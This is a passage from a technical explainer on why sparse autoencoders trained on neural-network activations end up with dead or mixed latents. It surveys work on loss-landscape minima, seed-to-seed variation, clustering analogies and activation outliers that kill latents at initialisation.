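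Even one live latent per concept isn't always enough for an SAE to recover every concept. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained L1 SAEs on 256 known concepts in 64 dimensions. None of the 200 runs recovered the full set, though nine-tenths of them used 256 latents and the rest used 512. For a typical concept, the best-matching latent had a cosine similarity of between 0.47 and 0.73, below the 0.95 required for a match. Reconstruction was still nearly perfect. Training for twice as long made almost no difference in the setting where Plascencia tried it.

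Plascencia also found no latent that was a clean mixture of two concepts, counting a latent as a merger if a positive combination of two concept directions reproduced its column almost exactly. The latents instead seem to have spread over many concepts at once.

These SAEs were much less sparse than those used on language models. With 256 latents, at least 75 were active on an average input, more than the number of dimensions, although only about four to eight concepts were present. An SAE with that many active latents can reconstruct its inputs without finding the concepts. In the 50-concept test from *Sparse but Wrong*, which had more dimensions than concepts and used the correct L0, one latent per concept was enough to find the concepts. The number of latents matters, but so do L0 and the overlap between concepts.

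*Beyond a Bag of Features* gives a rough idea of how many latents an SAE needs. It varied the width from 50 to 10,000 for data with 500, 1,000 or 5,000 independent concepts, and measured how well the SAEs resolved pairs of concepts. They generally began to succeed when the width was close to the number of concepts, though the study suggests that somewhat fewer latents may be enough. The threshold might be different for sparser data, because each concept was present on 20% of inputs, so even with 500 concepts, about 100 were present at once.

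### What an extra latent is worth

If live latents are scarce, a latent used to separate a mixture is unavailable to capture a concept that has no latent. By the earlier formula, splitting a latent shared by two equally common concepts lowers the average squared error by $p(1-c)$. Capturing a missing concept that is present with probability $r$ and perpendicular to everything already represented lowers the error by $r$.

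Suppose the two concepts each occur once in a thousand tokens, the missing concept occurs once in five thousand, and all three have strength 1 when they occur. The last column includes a JumpReLU penalty of $\lambda = 0.5$ for each active latent.

| Use of the extra latent | Gain without a penalty | Gain with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Split two similar concepts ($c = 0.9$) | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |
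| Split two unrelated concepts ($c = 0$) | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
| Capture the missing concept | 0.0002 | 0.0001 |

Without a penalty, capturing the missing concept is worth twice as much as splitting the similar ones. With a penalty, the two are worth the same, because capturing a concept activates an additional latent wherever the concept occurs, while splitting doesn't change how many latents are active. Splitting the unrelated concepts is worth much more than either, with or without the penalty. A shortage of latents can therefore make it worthwhile to leave similar concepts together, but splitting unrelated ones should be among the first uses of an extra latent, unless one of the two is very rare.

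*Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* models this choice for a whole SAE. In the simplest version of the model, every concept is a single direction and no latent is shared. Each new latent is then best used on the most common concept not yet captured, for a gain of $r(1-\lambda)$, so an SAE with $m$ latents captures the $m$ most common concepts.

The outcome can be very different if a common concept is a manifold, a continuous range of values spread over several dimensions. An SAE trained on points around a circle can keep lowering its loss by adding latents that each cover a shorter arc, and this may lower the loss more than capturing a rare concept would. In one simulation with a single manifold, an SAE with 100 million latents captured only 3 million concepts because most of the latents went to the manifold.

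It is unclear whether this happens in language models. When the points in the study's artificial data also varied in their distance from the centre, adding latents stopped helping the SAEs after about two per dimension. The study describes this variation as more realistic and the result as probably the strongest argument against the problem occurring.

All these comparisons assume that using a latent for one purpose prevents its use for another. An SAE with thousands of usable dead latents could split both pairs and capture the missing concept too. Competition between uses can therefore explain a persistent mixture only if most of the dead latents are unusable.

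### What larger SAEs do with added latents

Comparing SAEs of different widths shows what extra latents encode when they are present from the start of training. *Stitching SAEs of different sizes* (Bussmann and Leask, 2024), an early comparison, used eight SAEs for GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and two for Pythia-410M. About 65% of the latents in the larger SAE of a pair were similar to latents in the smaller one or were finer versions of them. The other 35% were new, meaning that their decoder columns had a cosine similarity of at most 0.7 with every decoder column in the smaller SAE.

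Bussmann and Leask tested this division on GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 latents by adding each of the larger SAE's latents to the smaller SAE individually.

| Latents from the larger SAE | Total | Lower the error | Raise the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | 657 | 628 | 29 |
| Similar or split | 879 | 281 | 598 |

The counts fit the pattern described earlier, in which new latents add information and similar ones mostly duplicate it. One new latent fires on "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller SAE fires on words such as "suggest" and "note", and the cosine similarity between the two is only 0.35. Adding all 657 new latents reduced the error by almost 10%.

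A latent for weekdays in the smallest GPT-2 SAE is an example of splitting. In the SAE with 49,152 latents, Bussmann and Leask found separate latents for individual days, and the original weekday latent was close to the average of these. The extra latents made the description finer, but the original latent represented one broad concept and wasn't multimodal.

The proportions don't measure how often extra width separates unrelated concepts. If a latent in the smaller SAE lies halfway between perpendicular concepts A and B, its cosine with a pure latent for either is about 0.707, just above the 0.7 threshold, so both pure latents would count as similar. If the mixed latent were closer to A, the latent for B would fall below the threshold and count as new. Bussmann and Leask call the threshold somewhat arbitrary, and Leask and colleagues later used 0.4 for Gemma Scope SAEs.

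These results show that adding latents to a small SAE reduces its error, though the benefit of each added latent falls steeply as the SAE grows. Going from 768 to 1,536 latents reduced the squared error from 2.72 to 2.22, while going from 49,152 to 98,304 reduced it only from 1.21 to 1.14. The average reduction per added latent was nearly 500 times smaller in the second case, though this ratio is approximate because L0 also changed slightly in both. A dead latent in a very wide SAE could therefore be put to real use and still barely reduce the overall loss. However, latents vary widely around this average, and one that separated two common unrelated concepts would still reduce the loss by much more.

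### More latents than concepts

Dead latents need not mean that anything is wrong if an SAE has more latents than there are concepts. In the theorem from Lee and colleagues, each direction gets its own latent if there are enough, and the surplus latents can have columns of zero at the lowest loss. The dead latents would then be spare, and no concepts would be mixed.

Trained SAEs often use surplus latents to duplicate concepts. In *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 160 latents on data with 80 known concepts. The SAEs learned several good copies of each concept instead of leaving half of the latents unused. They recovered the concepts well, but the best-matching copies varied from run to run.

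Plascencia's SAEs did much worse with the same ratio of latents to concepts. Doubling the width from 256 to 512 at the same settings raised the share of concepts with a matching latent from 0.1% to 3.6%. In five of the 20 wider SAEs, at least one concept had two or more matching latents, although nearly all the other concepts had none. In Zhang and Wang's synthetic SAEs, having eight latents per concept didn't make the latents purer. Extra latents can also become composites, as with the blue square. So an SAE can waste live latents on copies and combinations while other concepts remain mixed.

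The GPT-2 comparison suggests that SAEs for language models are not yet in this position, since the error was still falling at 98,304 latents. Some of that improvement may come from finer versions of existing latents, but the many new latents in wider SAEs indicate that narrower ones miss concepts. So in an SAE with 32,000 latents, there is probably still something for most of the dead ones to represent.

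The unused latents may still point in directions that are of little use. In one Gemma Scope SAE with 262 thousand latents, *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* examined a small group of live latents, many of which fire on single digits or letters. Each had a cosine similarity above 0.97 with its nearest neighbour, and that neighbour was always dead across more than 250 million tokens. Such a neighbour is an unused copy of a working latent. To take over an unrelated concept from a mixed latent elsewhere in the SAE, its direction would have to rotate by roughly 90 degrees.

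## Stuck points in the loss landscape

Training could turn a dead latent through 90 degrees if every small step lowered the loss, but small changes to a dead latent usually don't affect the loss. An SAE can therefore get stuck with one latent that mixes two concepts and one dead latent, even when splitting the concepts between them would lower the loss.

### A mixed latent next to a dead one

Suppose one latent in a ReLU SAE has a negative pre-activation on every input in a finite training set. The largest of these pre-activations is below zero by some margin, so small enough changes to the latent's encoder row and bias leave them all negative, and the latent stays inactive. Its decoder column then has no effect, so near this point the loss depends only on the other latents. If no small change to the other latents lowers the loss, then no small change to the whole SAE does, and the SAE is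 at a local minimum.

So the mixed latent's stability depends on whether it would be stable in an SAE without latent 2. If two equally common concepts have a cosine of 0.5 and there is no sparsity penalty, the earlier formula places the best single latent halfway between them, with an error of 0.25 per input. This latent and a strictly dead one therefore form a local minimum of the two-latent SAE, even though two pure latents would have no error.

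In *Semi-flat minima and saddle points by embedding neural networks to overparameterization*, Fukumizu, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2019) prove the general version for ReLU networks. Adding inactive units to a narrow network at a minimum always gives a minimum of the wider network, and the loss is flat in all the added parameters. In an SAE for activations of 768 numbers, each dead latent adds 1,537 such parameters, made up of 768 encoder weights, 768 decoder weights and a bias. The result depends on ReLU's hard threshold. With a smooth activation function such as tanh, small changes to the weights of a unit with zero output still change its output, so the loss gradient may not be zero in the wider network.

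A live copy of the mixed latent has a very different effect. Fukumizu and colleagues show that copying a unit usually produces a saddle point, where the gradient is zero but some directions lead down. For the perpendicular concepts A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), one can follow such a direction all the way to the split. Let two latents both fire, with these weights:

| | Encoder row | Decoder column |
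|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 | $(1+t,\ 1-t)$ | $\tfrac14(1+t,\ 1-t)$ |
| Latent 2 | $(1-t,\ 1+t)$ | $\tfrac14(1-t,\ 1+t)$ |

At $t = 0$ the latents are identical mixtures, and at $t = 1$ each represents one concept. The total error over one input with A and one with B is $(1-t^2)^2$, which falls steadily from 1 to 0. A spare latent can thus help split a mixture if it already fires on the same inputs, but a live copy of an unrelated latent can't, because it responds to neither A nor B.

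The argument for a local minimum holds only if the dead latent stays below its threshold on every training input. Under TopK, the threshold is the $K$-th largest pre-activation on each input, so even a latent with positive pre-activations can be stuck. A latent that fires once in ten million tokens doesn't meet this condition, although researchers would usually count it as dead.

In SynthSAEBench, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found more dead latents at an L0 of 15 than at higher settings, despite an auxiliary loss meant to revive them. These latents still fired, but too rarely to count as alive. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso take this as a sign that the SAEs settle into poor local minima. Very slow training could equally explain it, because a latent that fires even rarely can still receive a gradient.

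### One loss term per concept

Tang and colleagues offer a broader theory of how SAEs get stuck. It assumes that concepts are independent and so sparse that inputs with two or more of them hardly matter. The loss is then approximately

$$\tilde{\mathcal{L}} = \sum_d M_d\,\big\|w_d - W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,w_d)\big\|^2$$

where $w_d$ is the direction of concept $d$ and $M_d$ is the weight described earlier, the probability that the concept appears alone times its average squared strength. The theory leaves out biases and sparsity penalties.

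When the set of latents that fire on each concept is fixed, $\sigma$ either passes a pre-activation on unchanged or sets it to zero. If the encoder is also fixed, the output is a linear function of the decoder weights, so the squared error is convex in those weights and every local minimum is a global minimum. The same is true of the encoder weights when the decoder is fixed. Tang and colleagues call the loss piecewise biconvex because this holds separately within each firing pattern.

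A biconvex loss can still have bad stationary points. For example, $(1-uv)^2$ is convex in $u$ for fixed $v$, and in $v$ for fixed $u$. At $u = v = 0$ its value is 1, and changing only $u$ or only $v$ leaves it there. This is a partial minimum, a point that can't be improved by changing the encoder alone or the decoder alone. It isn't a local minimum, because setting both numbers to a small $t$ lowers the value to $(1-t^2)^2$. The two copies of a mixed latent followed the same curve.

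### The two-concept example, line by line

In the earlier example from Tang and colleagues, A and B each have a weight of 1. Latent 1 has the encoder row (1, 1) and the decoder column (½, ½), and latent 2 has zeros for both.

| Step | Concept A | Concept B |
|---|---|---|
| Input | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Pre-activations of latents 1 and 2 | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations after TopK | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
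| Output | (½, ½) | (½, ½) |
| Residual | (½, −½) | (−½, ½) |
| Squared error | ½ | ½ |
| Residual · column of latent 1 | 0 | 0 |

The total loss is 1. The gradient for latent 1's column is −2 times the sum of the residuals, each multiplied by latent 1's activation, and it is zero because the two residuals cancel. Each input's contribution to the gradient for latent 1's row is −2 times the last line of the table times the input, which is also zero. Latent 2 never fires, so it has no gradient. Since all the gradients are zero, this is a partial minimum, even though two pure latents would have a loss of 0.

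However, the point lies on a flat stretch of the loss because, as shown earlier, a single latent leaves the same error wherever it points between two equally common perpendicular concepts. Let latent 1's row and column both be $(\cos\theta, \sin\theta)$. The example is $\theta = 45°$, apart from a rescaling of the row and column that cancels out. At 0°, latent 1 reconstructs A perfectly and no longer fires on B. Latent 2 has no bias that keeps it from firing, so turning its row slightly towards B makes it the only latent that fires on B. Its column can then grow towards B, which lowers the loss.

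The SAE can therefore move from the mixture to the split along a path where the loss never rises. Training batches contain varying numbers of A and B, and this noise can move the SAE along the flat part of the path, where the gradient doesn't push it. If latent 2 had a negative bias that kept it inactive on B, the path would instead end with a pure latent for A and no latent for B.

When the weights are unequal, the loss along this stretch becomes $M_A\sin^2\theta + M_B\cos^2\theta$, which falls as the latent turns towards the concept with the larger weight. Ordinary gradient descent therefore turns a mixture of perpendicular concepts towards that concept. The slope is proportional to the difference between the weights, so this may be very slow if both concepts are rare or almost equally common.

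### The theorem on partial minima

Tang and colleagues also claim that such points are everywhere. Their theorem covers any assignment of concepts to latents in which each concept activates exactly one latent and at least one latent responds to several concepts. If some encoder can produce the assignment, then a partial minimum exists with that assignment and a positive loss. In an online walkthrough of the paper, Tang and colleagues write that gradient descent "can become permanently trapped" at these points. The theorem doesn't show this, because a partial minimum may be a saddle point or lie on a flat stretch. The paper lists the lack of a convergence guarantee for gradient descent as a limitation.

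The proof in the appendix also has a gap. It is meant to show that when any encoder that produces the assignment is paired with the best decoder for it, the encoder's gradient is zero too. The gradient for an encoder row is a weighted sum of concept directions, but the final step replaces each direction with a single number, the latent's pre-activation on that concept. This shows only that the gradient has no component along the encoder row itself. Its other components can be nonzero.

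The two-concept example shows the problem once A has a weight of 2 and B a weight of 1. For the encoder row (1, 1), the best decoder column is (⅔, ⅓), and the gradient for the row is

$$-2\left[\,2\cdot\tfrac19\,(1,0)\;-\;\tfrac29\,(0,1)\right] = \left(-\tfrac49,\ \tfrac49\right)$$

The gradient is nonzero, although its component along (1, 1) is zero, as the proof shows. A step of gradient descent strengthens the latent's response to A and weakens its response to B.

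The theorem as stated is false for perpendicular concepts of unequal weight, whichever encoder row is chosen. Let $z_A$ and $z_B$ be the latent's activations on the two concepts. If the decoder is the best one for the encoder, the two components of the latent's decoder column are in the ratio $M_A z_A : M_B z_B$. If the encoder is the best one for the decoder, they are in the ratio $z_A : z_B$. Both can hold only if $M_A = M_B$, as in the theorem's own example.

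For two concepts with a positive cosine, the best single latent from the earlier eigenvector calculation is a mixed partial minimum. Together with a strictly dead latent, it is a true local minimum, since no other single latent has a lower loss. But it may contain very little of the second concept. If the cosine is 0.01 and A's weight is 10% larger than B's, the latent lies less than 6° from A and fires on B at only about 0.11 of full strength. An even mixture is a local minimum only if the concepts overlap substantially or have almost identical weights. Under the earlier stability condition, an L1 penalty restricts this further.

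These calculations cover one pair of concepts in isolation. When many concepts are active on the same input, interference could either stabilise a mixture or break it up.

### Recovery of known concepts

Tang and colleagues built the Linear Representation Bench to see how often training finds the right latents. It is a set of artificial activations with 1,000 known concepts in 768 dimensions. Each concept appears in 1% of inputs, and no two have a cosine similarity above 0.1. The SAEs have 16,000 latents, 15,000 more than the number of concepts. A concept counts as recovered if its cosine similarity with some latent's encoder row exceeds a threshold, typically 0.9 or 0.95.

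| SAE | Concepts recovered | Average best cosine | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 84.9% | 0.983 | 54 |
| BatchTopK | 84.8% | 0.981 | 65 |
| Matryoshka | 83.7% | 0.982 | 59 |
| JumpReLU | 0% | 0.237 | 1,572 |
| ReLU | 0% | 0.205 | 2,787 |

The TopK SAE missed about 15% of the concepts, but most of these can't have been stuck in even mixtures of two concepts. Even if every recovered concept had a perfect cosine of 1, the missed ones would need an average best cosine of about 0.89 for the overall average to be 0.983. An even mixture of two perpendicular concepts has a cosine of only 0.71 with each. Most of the missed concepts therefore had a latent that pointed roughly in the right direction but fell short of the recovery threshold.

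Recovery also depended on $K$. In a separate test, TopK SAEs recovered all 1,000 concepts at $K = 32$, 93.9% at 64 and 86.7% at 128. An average input contains about ten concepts, so 32 active latents are more than enough. In the two-concept analysis, mixtures are hardest to escape when concepts are equally common, as they were in this test. If stuck mixtures were the main obstacle, there is no obvious reason they should vanish at $K = 32$. The lower recovery at higher $K$ fits better with $K$ being so loose a limit that the SAE can reconstruct well without matching the concepts exactly.

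The benchmark doesn't test the theory in the sparse regime that the theory assumes. With 1,000 concepts at a frequency of 1%, fewer than one input in 2,000 contains exactly one concept. In another test, TopK recovered 82.2% of concepts when about five were present per input and 98.8% when about 100 were. The paper labels the inputs with 100 concepts as the sparsest, but the results for one setting exactly match the main results, which shows that the labels are concept frequencies. Recovery therefore improved as the data moved further from the theory's assumption, at least over this range.

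### Zero loss without the true concepts

The ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs failed completely, for a reason that has little to do with getting stuck. In the approximate loss, the total is zero whenever

$$w_d = W_{\text{dec}}\,\sigma(W_{\text{enc}}\,w_d) \quad \text{for every concept } d$$

Many different SAEs can satisfy these equations, so perfect reconstruction doesn't identify the concepts. For A = (1, 0) and B = (0, 1), encoder rows of (1, ½) and (½, 1) with decoder columns of (4/3, −2/3) and (−2/3, 4/3) reproduce both concepts exactly, but both latents fire on both concepts. Tang and colleagues show a trained example with four concepts in which the loss is close to zero but none of the learned directions matches a concept.

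A sparsity limit can rule out such solutions. If only one latent may fire on each input, they fail because a single latent cannot reproduce two perpendicular directions. An L1 penalty that accounts for decoder column lengths also favours the pure solution, which has a penalty of 1 per concept instead of about 2.24. In the benchmark, the SAEs that recovered no concepts had more active latents than the data had dimensions, so sparsity hardly constrained them.

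The walkthrough describes this outcome as a different global minimum, not a bad local one. There is no error left, so a purer SAE would not reconstruct any better. This differs from the case of a mixed latent beside a dead one, where splitting the mixed latent would remove some of the error.

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, prove that the true concepts are the unique solution under narrow conditions for SAEs whose encoder and decoder share weights. If the concepts are extremely sparse and no two have a positive cosine, the true directions, with zeros for any surplus latents, reach the lowest possible loss. The proof of uniqueness also requires exactly as many latents as concepts.

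With spare latents, the solution is no longer unique, even in simple cases. Two latents that both point at A, each with weights of $a/\sqrt2$, together reconstruct A as well as one latent of full length. Cui and colleagues also show that recovery fails at moderate sparsity. Three concepts with directions 120° apart in a plane and strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 produce latent activations of 0.3, 0 and 0, so the SAE misses two of the three concepts even though its weights match the concept directions. These results don't establish whether gradient descent would reach the best solution.

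### Different seeds, different latents

If training can end at many different points in the loss landscape, SAEs that differ only in their random starting weights should learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this with SAEs trained on the same data in the same order. They paired each latent of one SAE with a latent of the other to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the encoder rows and once using the decoder columns. They counted a latent as shared if both pairings gave it the same partner and both cosine similarities were at least 0.7.

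Two TopK SAEs with 32,768 latents on Pythia-160M shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,072 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose compared nine Pythia SAEs and found that about 35% of the latents in each had no counterpart in the other eight.

Many of the unshared latents were still interpretable. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. The matching procedure paired it with a latent that fired on characters inside longer words, and the similarity between the two was only 0.10. A single training run therefore seems to miss concepts that another run finds, even when both use the same width and data.

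Getting stuck is only one possible reason why runs learn different latents. The network may represent more concepts than the SAE has latents, in which case each run may learn a different subset. Several arrangements may also have nearly the same loss. Longer training increased the overlap, so part of the difference comes from unfinished training rather than permanent traps. SAEs shared fewer latents across runs when they were wider or had a higher $K$, and SAEs with an L1 penalty shared more than TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity. L1 destabilises some mixtures that TopK doesn't, but Paulo and Belrose didn't count mixed latents, so we can't tell from their results whether this is why L1 SAEs share more latents.

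A threshold of 0.7 might hide some mixing, as in Bussmann and Leask's comparison, because an evenly mixed latent in one SAE can count as shared with a pure latent in the other.

### One centre for two clusters

Researchers have studied a similar trap in more detail in clustering. In k-means, the task is to place $k$ centres to minimise the average squared distance from each data point to its nearest centre. A TopK SAE with $K = 1$ would solve the same problem, with its decoder columns as the centres, if its active latent always had an activation of 1.

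*Structures of Spurious Local Minima in k-means* (Qian, Zhang and Chen, 2020) gives an example with three equally common clusters on a line, with midpoints at −2, 0 and 2. If each cluster extends 0.2 to either side of its midpoint, placing one centre on each cluster gives an average squared distance of about 0.013. But training can also stop with centres at −2.1, −1.9 and 1, so that two share the first cluster and the third lies between the other two clusters. The average squared distance is then about 0.68, roughly fifty times larger.

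This arrangement is stable because every point in the middle cluster is closer to the centre at 1 than to the one at −1.9. The boundary between the two centres is at −0.45, and the middle cluster begins at −0.2. Moving the centre at −1.9 slightly would therefore assign no new points to it and would only make it fit the first cluster less well.

Qian and colleagues prove that when clusters are far enough apart, all local minima have this form, apart from degenerate cases such as centres with almost no points. Several centres may share one cluster, and one centre may cover several clusters, but two centres can't cover three clusters between them. *Local Maxima in the Likelihood of Gaussian Mixture Models* (2016) shows that in these models, which replace each centre with a bell-shaped distribution, such solutions can be arbitrarily worse than the true one for any number of clusters above two.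 Qian and colleagues note that standard algorithms with random starting points can reach these solutions with high probability.

Extra capacity changes which errors are likely but doesn't remove the local minima. Chen and Xi (2020), in *Likelihood Landscape and Local Minima Structures of Gaussian Mixture Models*, prove that local minima keep this form even when the model has more components than the data has clusters. According to *A Geometric Approach to k-means* (2022), having too few centres makes it more likely that one centre covers several clusters, while having too many makes it more likely that several centres share one cluster. By analogy, an SAE with many more latents than concepts should have more duplicate latents and fewer that mix concepts, provided that the latents are alive at the start of training.

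The comparison is limited because an SAE latent can change its activation from one concept to another and a k-means centre can't. In the two-concept example, suppose latent 1's activation stays at 1 for both A and B while its column moves from (½, ½) to (½ + t, ½ − t). The loss rises from 1 to $1 + 4t^2$, so the mixture is a strict minimum. If the encoder can also adjust the activations, the loss stays at 1. K-means therefore makes mixtures of perpendicular concepts look more stable than they are in an SAE. The spare centre in Qian and colleagues' example is also a live duplicate, whereas the puzzle concerns dead latents. A dead latent is more like a centre too far from the data to be the closest centre to any point.

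### Mixtures in classical dictionary learning

Older dictionary learning methods are closer to SAEs because they represent each input as a sum of several directions, called atoms. Schnass (2018), in *Dictionary learning*, tried to recover 48 known atoms in 32 dimensions from noisy signals that each contained two of them. The algorithm, ITKrM, alternates between choosing the atoms for each signal and updating the atoms. From random starting points, it recovered 46 atoms in four of ten runs and 44 in the other six.

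For every two missing atoms, the learned dictionary contained one atom halfway between them and a duplicate of some other atom. Across the ten runs, 16 of the 480 learned atoms (about 3%) were these halfway mixtures. This is direct evidence that training can end with one unit covering two unrelated directions while another unit is redundant.

Schnass also sketches a proof that the mixtures are stable. Suppose an atom lies halfway between two missing atoms. A signal that contains only the first leaves a residual pointing towards the first and away from the second, and a signal that contains only the second leaves the opposite residual. The two residuals are equally common, so they cancel when the algorithm averages them. The redundant copy doesn't help, because the algorithm selects it mainly for signals that contain the atom it duplicates.

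The stability of these mixtures depends partly on how ITKrM updates its atoms. Each signal that uses an atom has the same influence on it, however strongly the atom responds, which pulls the atom back towards an even mixture. Gradient descent on the squared error gives more influence to inputs with higher activations, so nothing pulls an SAE latent back once it starts to favour one of two perpendicular concepts. The atoms in the experiment were also equally common. In a language model, unequal frequencies should break up many of the same mixtures, unless the concepts overlap.

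Schnass developed a version of the algorithm that doesn't require the correct number of atoms as an input. It removes duplicate and unused atoms and adds new ones based on what the dictionary fails to reconstruct. In tests on artificial data, it recovered the true atoms from starting dictionaries of various sizes.

Replacing a duplicate with a random direction works less well. In a high-dimensional space, a random direction is almost perpendicular to both missing atoms, so the mixed atom responds much more strongly to a signal that contains one of them. The new atom could be selected only for the rare signals that contain both missing atoms with opposite signs, because the mixed atom's two responses then cancel. Even then, the new atom responds weakly, and Schnass notes that the algorithm may never select it.

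## Why dead latents get no useful training signal

An SAE latent learns only from the inputs on which it fires. Take one latent with encoder row $w$, bias $\beta$ and decoder column $v$, so that its pre-activation is $u = w \cdot x + \beta$ and its activation is $z = \sigma(u)$. On a single input, the gradients of the loss are

$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v} = -2z\,r, \qquad \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial w} = s\,(\lambda - 2\,r \cdot v)\,x$$

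Here $r$ is the residual, $\lambda$ is the weight of an L1 penalty, and $s$ is 1 if the latent fires and 0 if it doesn't. The gradient for $\beta$ is the gradient for $w$ without the factor $x$.

When a ReLU latent has a negative pre-activation, $z$ and $s$ are both zero, so all three gradients are zero, no matter how large the residual is or how well $v$ would fit it. The gradient of the L1 penalty also contains $s$, so it is zero too.

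Under TopK there is no $\lambda$, and $s$ is 1 only if $u$ is among the $K$ largest pre-activations on that input. A latent can therefore respond strongly to concept B and still get no gradient if $K$ other latents respond more strongly wherever B occurs. JumpReLU is slightly less strict because training uses an artificial derivative for the threshold, so a latent that comes close to its threshold can get a gradient that lowers the threshold.

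A dead latent can therefore return only if something else in the SAE changes. Under TopK, it can return if the other latents' pre-activations fall. Under ReLU, it can return only if the decoder offset $b_{\text{dec}}$ changes, and only in designs that subtract $b_{\text{dec}}$ from $x$ before encoding. In other designs, a ReLU latent that is inactive on all the training data stays inactive, unless leftover momentum in the optimiser moves its weights enough to reactivate it.

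### Latents that start out dead

Simon and colleagues investigated why dead latents are so rare on GPT-2 and so common on AlphaFold3. They found that in the worst cases most latents were dead before the first training step, although they had expected outliers in the activations to disrupt training gradually.

The biases are zero at that point, so a latent's pre-activation is just $w \cdot x$. If $\mu$ is the mean activation over all inputs, this splits into two parts:

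$$w \cdot x = \underbrace{w \cdot \mu}_{\text{constant}} + \underbrace{w \cdot (x - \mu)}_{\text{varies with the input}}$$

Suppose one dimension of $x$ is about 1,000 on every input, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A latent with a weight of +0.01 on that dimension gets a constant +10 and fires on every input, while one with a weight of −0.01 gets −10 and never fires. Whether a latent fires depends on what the input contains only if its weight on that dimension is near zero.

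Simon and colleagues measure the severity of such outliers by $\gamma = \|\mu\| / \|\sigma\|$, where $\sigma$ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. For a random row of length one in $d$ dimensions, the constant part has a spread of $\|\mu\|/\sqrt{d}$ across latents, and the varying part has a spread of about $\|\sigma\|/\sqrt{d}$ across inputs. Over 100,000 inputs, the varying part should reach about 4.26 times its spread at most. A ReLU latent is dead if its constant part is too negative for even that to lift it above zero. The dimension $d$ cancels, and the expected share of dead latents is

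$$P_{\text{ReLU}} = \Phi\!\left(-\frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right), \qquad P_{\text{TopK}} \approx \Phi\!\left(t - \frac{4.26}{\gamma}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. The TopK formula has the extra term $t$ because a latent must also outrank nearly all the others. With $K = 64$ and 8,192 latents, $t$ is 2.42.

| $\gamma$ | Never above zero | Never in the top 64 |
|---|---|---|
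| 3 | 8% | 84% |
| 8 | 30% | 97% |
| 15 | 39% | 98% |
| Very large | 50% | 99% |

AlphaFold3 has a $\gamma$ of about 15, and about 98% of its SAE's latents were dead at the start. Across 454 combinations of model and layer, covering language, vision, protein and genome models, $\gamma$ had a Spearman correlation of 0.89 with the share of latents that never reached the top $K$ and 0.82 with the share that never rose above zero. This is strong evidence because the formulas have no fitted parameters.

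This evidence covers only the start of training, and the fit isn't perfect. In some layers of the protein model ESM3, the varying part occasionally reaches eight times its spread, which activates latents that the formula counts as dead. The correlations also depend on rescaling each token's activation before measuring $\gamma$. Without this step, the correlation within the vision model DINOv3-7B is −0.61, because the layers with the worst outliers also have the most uneven activation sizes across tokens.

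### Why training doesn't repair the damage

The SAEs in this study subtract a learned offset before encoding. If the offset reached $\mu$, the constant part would disappear, so training should eventually revive the dead latents.

On artificial data with $\gamma = 20$, latents with positive pre-activations that ranked below the top $K$ became active again within about 200,000 steps, because the live latents that had dominated the top $K$ reduced their activations. Latents with permanently negative pre-activations recovered much more slowly, and did not recover at all when Simon and colleagues froze the offset.

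The offset learns more slowly when $\gamma$ is larger. When $\gamma$ was 5 or below, the offset reached about 99% of the mean within 200,000 steps. At 20, it had reached about 90% after two million steps. At 30 or more, it had reached only 50% to 70% by then, and 75% to 90% of latents were still dead.

The offset learns the mean slowly because its gradient doesn't grow with the size of the mean. An encoder row's gradient does, since it contains the factor $x$. Live latents therefore learn to reconstruct the mean first, which removes the residual the offset would have learned from. The offset reached 99% of the mean in about 120,000 steps when all latents were frozen, but only 87% after a million steps when the latents were also learning.

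How well dead latents recover also depends on the absolute size of the mean. AlphaFold3 and one layer of ESM3 have the same $\gamma$ of about 15, and about 98% of latents started out dead in both. But AlphaFold3's mean is about 160 times longer. After the same amount of training, 98% of its SAE's latents were still dead, compared with 83% for ESM3.

Revival can cause new deaths. When the live latents reduce their activations, some drop below zero on every input. At $\gamma = 20$, these deaths offset half of the revivals in the top $K$, and from about $\gamma = 30$ they offset nearly all of them. The number of dead latents can therefore stay flat while many latents die and revive.

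### Subtracting the mean

The remedy is to start the offset at the centre of the data instead of at zero. This reduced the share of latents dead at the start from 83% to nearly zero on ESM3, and from 98% to under 5% on AlphaFold3. It made little difference on GPT-2 and Pythia, where $\gamma$ is low.

The choice of centre affects how many latents die. In four of the 19 models, a few tokens with huge activations distort the ordinary average. For one layer of the language model ModernBERT, starting from the average raised the share of dead latents from 55% to 89%. Starting from the geometric median, which extreme tokens barely affect, reduced it to zero.

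Centring failed on the genome model Evo1, where 73% of latents were still dead at the start and about 58% after training. Four of the 4,096 principal directions hold 99% of the variance in Evo1's activations, and latents that line up with those four always fill the top $K$. Rescaling the data so that every direction has equal variance reduced the share of latents dead at the start to zero.

Language models have a milder form of this problem. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (Wang, Ge and colleagues, 2025) found that the outputs of attention layers, which move information between tokens, effectively use about 60% of the available dimensions. The residual stream, the running total passed from layer to layer, uses about 90%. The table gives the share of dead latents in SAEs with 32,768 latents on Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 dimensions.

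| Layer and location | Effective dimensions | L0 = 32 | L0 = 64 | L0 = 128 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7, attention output | 2,351 | 90% | 76% | 57% |
| 7, residual stream | 3,664 | 7% | 0.1% | 0% |
| 15, attention output | 2,506 | 80% | 55% | 26% |
| 15, residual stream | 3,611 | 46% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 23, attention output | 2,654 | 70% | 57% | 39% |
| 23, residual stream | 3,634 | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

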